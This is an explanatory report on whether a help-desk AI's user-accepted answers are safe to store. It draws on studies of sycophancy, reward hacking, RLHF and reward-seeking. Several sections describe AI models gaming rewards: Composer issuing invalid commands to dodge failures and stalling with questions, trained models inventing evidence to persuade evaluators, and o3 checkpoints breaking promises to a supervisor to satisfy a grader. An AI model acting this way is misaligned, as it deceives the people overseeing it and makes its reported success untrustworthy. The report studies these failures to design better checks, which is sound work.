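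OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed the use of memory, and brought in fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made matters worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Its account includes no experiment that separates these causes, so it doesn't show how much flattery the ratings alone would have produced, and it gives no figures for factual accuracy.

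OpenAI's pre-release checks did not stop the update. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the users' response. Thumbs ratings were thus used in training and as part of the evidence that the training had worked. A help desk that tests its model on accepted answers has the same problem.

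OpenAI has since promised to block releases over such behaviour even when trials with users go well. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help with the phone answer, because an employee who accepts the steps at once may be locked out an hour later, but not with faults that users never notice, such as a disabled security check.

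In Meta's work with hearts, Han and colleagues found that their reward model predicted users' approval well. Over ten updates to the chatbot, the share of hearts it predicted had a correlation of 0.95 with the share users gave. They recommend using the model only alongside separate checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety, because by itself it mainly captures a positive tone and can therefore be a poor guide to correctness even when it predicts approval well.

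A different Meta team decided against using such signals as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained models to predict several user signals, including a thumbs-up, and found biases in them. Users often left a clarifying question unrated and gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed, so the predictions favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot was thanking them or wishing them good night, which rewarded flattery. The share of positive ratings also varied with the type of conversation, so a predictor could rely on recognising a romantic role play instead of judging the reply.

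The first of these biases would matter at a help desk. The best reply to the employee with the new phone might be to ask whether any other device is registered on the account. Few people would click accept on a question, so a model trained on clicks would learn to give the five steps without asking.

Nie and colleagues took their main reward from trained annotators who compared pairs of replies, and used the thumbs-up predictions only to help choose training examples. Annotators' ratings can also mislead if a model is optimized too heavily for them. A reward model based on user conversations rated the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, yet in a live trial use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a preference rate above 65% as a warning sign.

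A model can also become less accurate as it becomes more popular. In human comparisons, successive versions before the public launch became steadily more competitive with GPT-4o. But the last of them scored lower than the standard Llama model of the same size on all eight tests that Nie and colleagues report, which cover knowledge, reasoning, coding, mathematics and following instructions. On one set of difficult mathematics problems, it scored 50.5%, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model. The team was building a social companion and accepted some loss on such tests. The comparison does not show which part of the training caused the lower scores.

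### Loopholes in a live reward

Cursor later applied its method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version every five hours. In a trial with users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. As the Copilot study suggested, edits that stay in the code are better evidence than immediate acceptances.

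Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes during training. It issues commands to other programs, and Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid command. The model began to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1, a task with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of −0.4, so the model does better if the example is discarded. Cursor closed this loophole by counting invalid commands as failures.

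The second loophole was to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question. The model learned to do this because part of the reward depended on its edits, and it was not penalized for code it had not written. The share of replies containing an edit would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward. Cursor's reward encouraged too many clarifying questions, while Meta's thumbs-up data discouraged them. In both cases, the reward had little to do with whether the user's request was unclear.

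Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is easier to catch in live training than in a simulation. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users who need working code will complain. The researchers treat each attempt to game the reward as a bug report. Their argument is persuasive for the two loopholes they found, which showed up as invalid commands and missing edits. But if training made the model's errors more convincing, there would be no such sign. Users would complain less and the acceptance rate would rise, just as they would if the model had improved.

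### Errors that evaluators found more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval has this effect. They trained two small models and compared people's judgements of the models' outputs before and after training.

In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the text and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct judgements and did not tell them which version of the model had produced each output.

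The researchers used three rewards. The first came from a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the second came from one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. The third, used for programming, was for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, as a stand-in for what people would check. None of the rewards came from clicks by people using a product.

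| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | Judgements that were wrong, before | Judgements that were wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

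Wen and colleagues report that correctness barely rose in any of the three cases. Approval corresponds to the acceptance rate, $A$, and the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved corresponds to the false accept rate, $a_0$. If correctness had stayed the same, then by the table's figures wrong outputs would account for 8.4 of the 9.4 extra points of approval in the second case and the whole increase in the other two. The formula predicts this pattern when errors become more convincing.

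The trained question-answering model invented evidence that evaluators found more believable, such as quotations with statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that were harder to read but often passed every test the evaluators thought of. Training with true correctness as the reward instead raised correctness and increased evaluators' approval of wrong outputs much less.

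Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect, because the bugs made the training unrealistic and easy to game. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. The original paper's description of its training data is also concerning, because it lists the question and the answer options as inputs to the question-answering model, but not the text that the question was about. A model without the text could hardly learn to find the right answer, so persuasion was almost the only way left to earn more reward.

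*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* describes its counter-evidence as not comprehensive and adds that feedback from annotators differs in important ways from feedback from users. The figures from Wen and colleagues are therefore weak evidence about what ordinary training on human approval does. They may be more relevant to a help desk's hardest questions, because a model that has to explain how to replace a phone, with no page on the subject, is in much the same position as one answering questions about a text it has not seen.

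### Learning to follow the grader

Beyond teaching a model particular tricks, training could give it a more general tendency to produce whatever it has learned that its grader rewards, even when the people it works for want something else. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in o3, an OpenAI model trained with a large amount of reinforcement learning, using versions saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The graders in this run were automated, so the study does not involve clicks or human ratings.

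A model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell these models apart, the researchers trained one copy of each saved version on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, which it needed to complete a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

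| Stage of training | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what the documents said the grader wanted. Its rate of broken promises was already close to 87% before it received any documents, so the main change came from learning that honesty would earn a reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

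The researchers repeated the exercise with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Their choices between the other parties changed much less, which makes it unlikely that later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on some sets and mixed on others. The researchers tested a few saved versions from one training run, mostly on coding tasks, and o3 had further training before its release.

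Højmark and colleagues warn that with a flawed grader, such a model favors answers that look correct over answers that are correct. If a help desk trained its model on accept clicks, its users would be the grader. Nobody has run the same test on a model trained that way, and a few thousand clicks may well be too few to produce the effect. If it did occur, the company would have trouble detecting it with questions that users can judge for themselves, because the answer they accept to a question about a jammed printer, for example, is usually the one that works. On the question about the new phone, a model that followed its users' approval would confidently give the five steps, while one trained on correctness might reply that it had no page on the subject.

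## What would justify storing an answer

Storing the phone answer saves the next employee time if the answer is right and locks that employee's account if it is wrong. How sure the company needs to be before storing it depends on the size of the benefit and the harm.

### A threshold set by the harm

Let $B$ be the benefit of reusing a correct answer and $H$ the harm of reusing a wrong one, both compared with sending the employee to a technician. If the answer has a probability $c$ of being correct, storing it helps on average only when

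$$c\,B > (1-c)\,H, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad c > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

Suppose a correct answer saves 20 minutes of work and a wrong one locks an account, which wastes three hours. The harm is then nine times the benefit, so an answer is worth storing only if it is more than 90% likely to be correct. In the example help desk, an accepted answer is only 85.7% likely to be correct. If the company stored 1,000 such answers and reused each one once, it would save about 286 hours and lose about 429.

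The company needs odds of at least $H/B$ to one that an answer is correct before storing it, and a click provides odds of six to one. A click would therefore be enough when a wrong answer does less than six times as much harm as a correct one does good, as with a tip about printer settings. $H$ should include the harm done when the model copies a stored mistake into answers to other questions.

The rule gives a different result if the alternative is a new answer from the same model, because that answer may be wrong too. Storing an accepted answer can then be an improvement even below the threshold, though this would still be worse than sending the employee to a technician.

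### What a second check adds

Users of the example help desk accepted 7,200 correct answers and 1,200 wrong ones in a month. Suppose a second check passes 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and its mistakes are independent of the users'. It passes 6,840 of the correct answers and 240 of the wrong ones, so 96.6% of the remaining answers are correct. The company loses 360 correct answers and keeps out 960 wrong ones.

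With the same figures as before, reusing each remaining answer once would save 1,560 hours overall. That is about 11 minutes for each of the 8,400 answers checked, so a half-hour check by a technician would take more time than it saved. If the company expected to reuse each answer ten times, the same check would easily be worthwhile.

On the hard questions, only half of the accepted answers are correct. The second check raises that share to 82.6%, which is still below the threshold even though the check works just as well on these questions.

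Users and checkers may also make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two language models that judge the same claims, and it applies equally to a user and a checker. If users accept a share $a_0$ of wrong answers and the checker passes a share $k_0$, the share that gets past both is

$$a_0 k_0 + \rho\sqrt{a_0(1-a_0)\,k_0(1-k_0)}$$

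Here $\rho$ is the correlation between their mistakes, which is zero when the mistakes are independent. In the example, a correlation of 0.3 would raise the number of wrong answers that pass both from 240 to about 358, and accuracy would fall from 96.6% to 95.0%. At most 400 could pass both, because the checker passes only 400 of the month's 2,000 wrong answers. In that worst case, accuracy would be 94.5%. On the hard questions, the worst case is 74.0%.

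A strict checker therefore limits the damage from shared mistakes, while a lenient one that misses the same errors as users adds little. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they tested 15 models on five sets of claims. Up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families made their errors less correlated but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim.

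They also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The company could ask a checker separately whether the employee must delete the old phone before registering the new one, and whether the employee must register the new phone first. A checker that agrees with both statements is wrong about at least one. A checker that confidently accepts the false statement and rejects the true one passes this test, so the method is better at finding inconsistent answers than consistent mistakes.

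Adding more models brings less independent evidence than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that $n$ correlated judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

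where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. It was 0.391 on the main dataset, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would have been right 99.99% of the time. The sentence pairs included many on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" are debatable. Human annotators did better on the same measure, with scores between 4.0 and 5.8 across three datasets.

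*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, in one large collection of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and that this rate was higher for more accurate models.

Two attempts are somewhat less likely to share an error if they differ in form. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) describes an experiment in which models wrote formal descriptions of what a program should do. When two descriptions in the same formal language were both wrong, they contained the same error 25.2% of the time on one test and 10.1% on another. For descriptions in two different languages, the figures were 21.9% and 5.7%. A larger change in the kind of evidence should help more, such as having a technician try the five steps on a test account, because the result doesn't depend on how convincing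 the steps sound.

### Checking the answer against its sources

The system can check each accepted answer against the company's documents. *Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025) tested a system that checks its own answers this way before storing them, without using user clicks. A model estimates how strongly the retrieved texts support each sentence, and the average score must be at least 0.65. The system also checks that every cited document was retrieved and that the answer isn't nearly identical to one already stored.

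On four sets of questions, this system stored an average of 140 answers, while a version without checks stored all 500. It found a similar enough stored text for 40.6% of test questions, compared with 20.3% for a fixed store and 70.5% for the unchecked version. Chinthala calls the method safe but did not measure how many stored answers were correct. The experiment shows that the checks are selective, which is useful only if most of the answers they reject are wrong.

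Averaging over sentences is risky for procedures. Suppose four of the five phone steps each score 0.95 for support from a company page, and step three scores 0.05. The average is 0.77, so the answer passes. A help desk should require support for every step.

It should also count only documents staff wrote. In Chinthala's design, stored answers join the texts the system retrieves, so they can support later answers. The wrong phone answer could then serve as a source for the wrong tablet answer.

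Even a perfect source check would reject some correct answers at a help desk. No company page covers replacing a phone, so the check would reject the correct steps along with the faulty ones. It works best on answers that restate existing pages, and the company has less reason to store those answers.

An answer can also have good sources and still be wrong. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that answers students' questions about university policies. Three people scored its answers from 0 to 2 for support in the documents and for correctness. On ten questions about deferring an exam, the average was 2.0 for support but 1.37 for correctness. Across all 43 questions, the averages were 1.63 and 1.24. The raters agreed more about support than about correctness, which suggests that support is easier to judge.

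Automated checks can be accurate when they have something reliable to compare with. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model's grading of answers to legal questions with the verdicts of two people who had the official answers. The model passed 85% of the answers they judged correct and only 3% of those they judged wrong. If a help desk had a checker this good and its mistakes were independent of the users', 99.4% of the answers left after its check would be correct. But a company that already has an official answer to a question can store that instead.

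Without such a reference, automated checks miss more. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a model that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. People confirmed 83% of the mistakes it reported in 60 papers, but it found only 60% of 90 mistakes that researchers had planted. Finding mistakes in a long paper is probably harder than finding one in five steps, but a checker that passed 40% of wrong answers would pass twice as many as the one in the example.

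### Expert review, before and after seeing the answer

A technician who knows the company's rule about deleting phones can catch an error that no document reveals. Several of the systems described earlier already require a person's approval, but the reliability of that approval depends on how the reviewer checks the answer. A technician who reads the five steps quickly between calls may find step three as plausible as the employee did.

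Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing AI models, shows that quick expert review can leave many wrong answers in place. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research company FutureHouse concluded that about 29% of the official chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading. The expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check the answers' accuracy. The exam's makers later put the share of wrong answers at 18%, which is still higher than the 14.3% in the example store.

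The AI's answer may also influence the people reviewing it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies a way to avoid this. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer. If the person and the AI agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides the case.

Berger and colleagues compared this method with the usual one, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. They used ten existing datasets with about 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, faked videos and whether a convicted person would be arrested again. They simulated the new method by combining the AI's answers with judgements that people had made without AI, and did not test it live.

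The independent method was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It did better because the AI was right 77% of the time, yet people who saw correct advice that contradicted their own view adopted it in only 34% of cases. A second person who judged independently agreed with the AI in 71% of such cases.

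When the AI was wrong, the independent method was 11.9 points less accurate than giving people advice. For a company deciding what to store, this matters more than the overall gain, because a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. Berger and colleagues' averages imply that the first person and the AI agreed on a right answer in about 56% of cases and on a wrong one in about 10%, so about 85% of the answers they agreed on were right, compared with 77% of the AI's answers overall. Independent agreement is better evidence than the AI's answer alone, but in these tasks it would not have met the 90% threshold.

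Most of these judgements were a choice between two options, so any two people who were wrong gave the same answer. Two people who independently write out a procedure are less likely to make the same mistake by chance, although both could make the natural mistake of deleting the old phone first. The main obstacle is that a technician who writes the procedure from scratch has already done the work the assistant was meant to save. A quicker check would be to ask the technician one question before showing the answer, such as what an employee should do first when replacing a phone. Berger and colleagues did not test this.

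### What happens after the click

If the employee follows the steps and the account locks, the company's sign-in system records the lock. The employee may also reopen the ticket, call a technician or ask the assistant again. These events happen after the employee tries the answer, so they can reveal mistakes the employee missed when reading it.

Suppose half of the people who follow a wrong answer open a new ticket within a week, compared with 5% of those who follow a correct one. These rates are invented, like those for the second check. A week without a new ticket would raise the probability that an accepted answer is correct from 85.7% to 91.9%, just above the threshold. A new ticket would lower it to 37.5%, low enough to justify withdrawing the answer until someone checks it.

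A week without a follow-up ticket is weaker evidence that an answer was correct if the employee never tried the steps, or gave up and borrowed a colleague's computer. It also does little to rule out faults that cause no visible trouble, such as a disabled security check, or to show that the answer works for people in a different situation, such as those without a second registered device. The company should therefore record what devices the employee had, as well as whether a ticket followed. Using later tickets this way is supported by reasoning rather than testing, although Cursor's use of edits that stay in the code is a tested example of the same idea in programming.

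The system could also ask other people. *Lifelong and Interactive Learning of Factual Knowledge in Dialogues* (Mazumder, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proposed this for a system that learns facts from its users. In its example, a user asks which country Boston is in. The system hasn't learned the relation "located in country", so it asks for an example, and the user replies that London is in the UK. It then asks for a fact about Boston and learns that Harvard University is there. From these and other facts in its knowledge base, it infers that Boston is in the USA.

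The system stores the facts that the user supplied, but not its own conclusion, which nobody has verified. Mazumder and colleagues suggest that it could later ask other users about the conclusion in a related conversation. They point out that the person who asked the question may not know the answer, and so may be unable to confirm it. An accept button has this problem because it relies on the person who asked to judge the answer.

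At the help desk, the assistant could ask an employee who replaced a phone last month which device they registered or deleted first. That employee has done the task and hasn't seen the generated steps. But other users can also be wrong, and their answers may depend on which devices they had.

Mazumder and colleagues did not test this kind of verification. They examined whether facts from a simulated user, which were always true, helped the system answer questions. When the user could supply up to three facts about an unfamiliar item instead of one, the share of questions answered correctly at the first attempt rose from 22.1% to 25.3% on one dataset but barely changed on the other.

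### Whether a model can replace the users

An automated judge is cheaper than a technician and can review every answer, so a company might want to rely on it instead of its users. Researchers disagree about whether user feedback adds much to what a strong model can produce without it.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two collections of real chatbot conversations, LMSYS and WildChat. They took answers that users had complained about and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, write new ones. In one version they gave it only the original question, and in the other they also gave it the first answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models on the new answers and had GPT-4 score them on MT-Bench, which has short questions written by people, and WildBench, which has longer, harder questions from real use.

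| Model and source of conversations | MT-Bench, without complaint | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, without complaint | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Including the complaints helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu and colleagues also used a reward model to compare the two versions of the new answers for LMSYS directly. The model scored the version written with the complaint higher 19% of the time when it was given just the original question, and 48% of the time when it was also given the complaint.

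Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such results reflect a fault in the judges. They found that users' objections helped models repair answers, but a strong judge often preferred a revision that left the problem in place. They also tested whether a model has trouble judging problems that it can't fix without help. Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions by a smaller model, where only one revision in each pair had repaired a planted error. It chose the repaired one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error on its own, and 72.2% of the time when it could fix the error only after a user's objection.

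When a judge compared an original answer with a copy that differed only in the planted error, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. Judges did worse when the two revisions also differed in other ways, and the researchers found signs that they favoured changes in style. A help desk judge would be closer to this harder case, because it would usually see one fluent answer with no error-free version to compare it with.

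This reply weakens the conclusions that Liu and colleagues drew from automated scores, but it doesn't fully explain their results. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which would lower its scores on WildBench, where the instructions are usually clear. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they did not train any models on the feedback, so this remains untested.

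The two studies support using an automated judge alongside users' objections, not in place of them. If a model wrote step three because it didn't know the company's rule, another model without access to that rule can't spot the mistake any better, whereas the employee has evidence of it because their account locked.

Neither study supports relying on accept clicks, because the repairs in both were based on complaints. Liu and colleagues also found that users rarely gave praise. In the LMSYS conversations, where people come to test chatbots, praise tended to follow poorer questions, and some users praised the chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused. In WildChat, which is closer to everyday use, the questions that led to praise were better than average. Approval can therefore mean quite different things on two chatbot services.

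### Corrections in the user's own words

If complaints carry more information than approval, a help desk could store what users write when an answer is wrong. *Enhancing LLMs through human feedback* (Pelc, Kamhi and colleagues, 2025) describes an Intel system called FLARE that does this. When a user dislikes an answer and writes a correction, a language model rewrites the correction as a self-contained statement, and the system stores it with a cleaned-up version of the question. When a later question is similar enough, the system adds the stored correction to the answering model's input.

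The most realistic test used 210 comments that Intel staff and customers had written over a year about an assistant for wireless technology. Pelc and colleagues rephrased 80 of the original questions and asked them again. FLARE retrieved relevant feedback for 76 of them, or 95%, but used the feedback in its answers only 61% of the time. In one case, a user had pointed out that a manufacturer used only two of three models, but the new answer still listed all three.

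These figures measure how often the system found and used corrections, not how often the corrections were right. On a separate set of 30 trivia questions, FLARE raised the average score from 3.06 to 3.91 out of 5, as scored by a language model.

If the company added the correct order of steps as a comment but left the wrong phone answer in the store, the help-desk model could retrieve the correction and still follow the wrong answer. The company should therefore also take the wrong answer out of retrieval. Pelc and colleagues also acknowledge that FLARE gives every retrieved comment equal weight, whatever its age or its author's expertise, and they leave better weighting to future work.

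### How many stored answers to audit

None of these checks measures how accurate the company's store is, so the company needs to audit it. According to *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how to build and maintain knowledge bases, the usual practice is to have people judge a few hundred randomly chosen statements of each type.

If a technician tests 200 entries and finds 28 errors, the estimated error rate $\hat e$ is 14%. The usual 95% margin of error for a sample of $n$ entries is

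$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat e\,(1-\hat e)}{n}}$$

which gives about 4.8 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 9% and 19%. The company can't yet conclude that the store falls short of 90% accuracy, because an error rate of 10% is inside that range. If 400 entries contained 56 errors, the margin would be 3.4 points and the whole range would lie above 10%. Halving the margin takes four times as many entries. For a small store the margin is slightly narrower, because the sample covers more of it.

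The company may only need to decide whether to admit a batch of new answers. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) recommends acceptance sampling, a method from industrial quality control, for such decisions about labelled data. For example, a technician could test 60 answers from each month's batch and admit the batch if no more than two are wrong. A batch with 14% errors would pass less than 1% of the time, while one with 2% errors would pass 88% of the time.

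Testing related entries together can save time, since a technician who has set up a test account can try several sign-in procedures on it. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes sampling groups of related entries and limiting how many the reviewer checks in each group. Related entries may share a mistake, so a grouped sample usually has to be larger than a sample of entries drawn individually to give the same precision, and its margin of error needs a different formula.

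What the audit measures also depends on what it samples. A random sample of entries estimates the share of the store that is wrong, while a random sample of the times users received a stored answer estimates how often they get a wrong one. These rates can be very different if a few entries account for most of the traffic. Questions about account security should have a separate sample, because a good average can hide errors on them.

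Auditors make mistakes too. If the technician only reads the entries and misses 30% of the wrong ones, a measured error rate of 14% means a true rate of 20%. An audit also corrects only the entries it covers. If 14% of a store's 2,000 entries are wrong and the company fixes the 28 it finds in a sample of 200, about 250 wrong entries remain. The statistics behind audits are well established, but how well a company's audit works depends on whether its technicians try the answers or only read them.

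### Making mistakes easier to find and undo

The company can limit the harm from errors that get past every check by giving new entries trial status. The system would keep a trial entry apart from the trusted store and show it only to some of the people who ask the question, with a note that nobody has checked it. It would not use the entry as an example for other answers, as training material or as ground truth in a test.

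During the trial, the system would record everyone who saw the entry, including those who didn't click, and compare how many later needed help with how many did among people sent to a technician instead. At the invented rates above, ten people shown a wrong answer would file about five new tickets, while ten shown a correct one would usually file none or one. The company should assign people to the two groups at random, since those who choose to try an unchecked answer may be better at solving problems on their own.

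Trial status is a poor fit for the phone answer, because five of those tickets could mean five locked accounts. When an answer can do this much harm, a technician should try the steps on a test account first. The case for trial status rests only on reasoning, but it follows from the weaknesses of clicks described earlier. Trial status records outcomes as well as approvals, and it keeps an entry from spreading before the outcomes are known.

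A record of each entry's origin should include who accepted it, what that person had tried, which sources and stored answers the model saw, and which version of the model wrote it. The company could then give more weight to acceptance from a technician who had tested the answer than to a click made only to stop a reminder. It could also re-examine every answer from a model later found to guess often. Systems such as MEM-SQL already keep part of this record, but so far only reasoning supports the benefit of weighting entries by their origin.

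Expiry dates deal with answers that were once correct but have gone out of date. Suppose 2% of the company's procedures change each month. An entry that starts with a 96.6% chance of being correct would fall below the 90% threshold during the fourth month. The system could then stop retrieving it until someone confirms it again. A single lifetime for all entries would be wasteful, because instructions for a sign-in page change more often than the address of an office. The company should also suspend related entries whenever it changes a procedure. It would have to set the intervals using its own history of changes.

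When someone finds an error, the origin records also show where it may have spread. If a technician discovers the mistake in the phone answer, the system can look up every stored answer the model wrote with that entry in view, and then every answer it wrote with those in view. Some of these answers will be correct, so the system should suspend them for review instead of deleting them, along with any general rules it derived from them.

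Limited direct evidence suggests that correcting a store early improves later answers. *BeliefBank* (2021) describes a system that stores a model's answers to simple factual questions and uses them when it answers more. In a brief test, a person corrected all the wrong entries, six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. The system's final accuracy and consistency scores were each two percentage points higher than the corrections alone would explain. The researchers call the result preliminary, and the person corrected wrong entries directly without tracing what the model had derived from them. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, deletion based on known correct answers also helped all three agents. It is reasonable to extend these results to suspending the tablet answer because the model wrote it with the faulty phone steps in its context, but neither study tested this.
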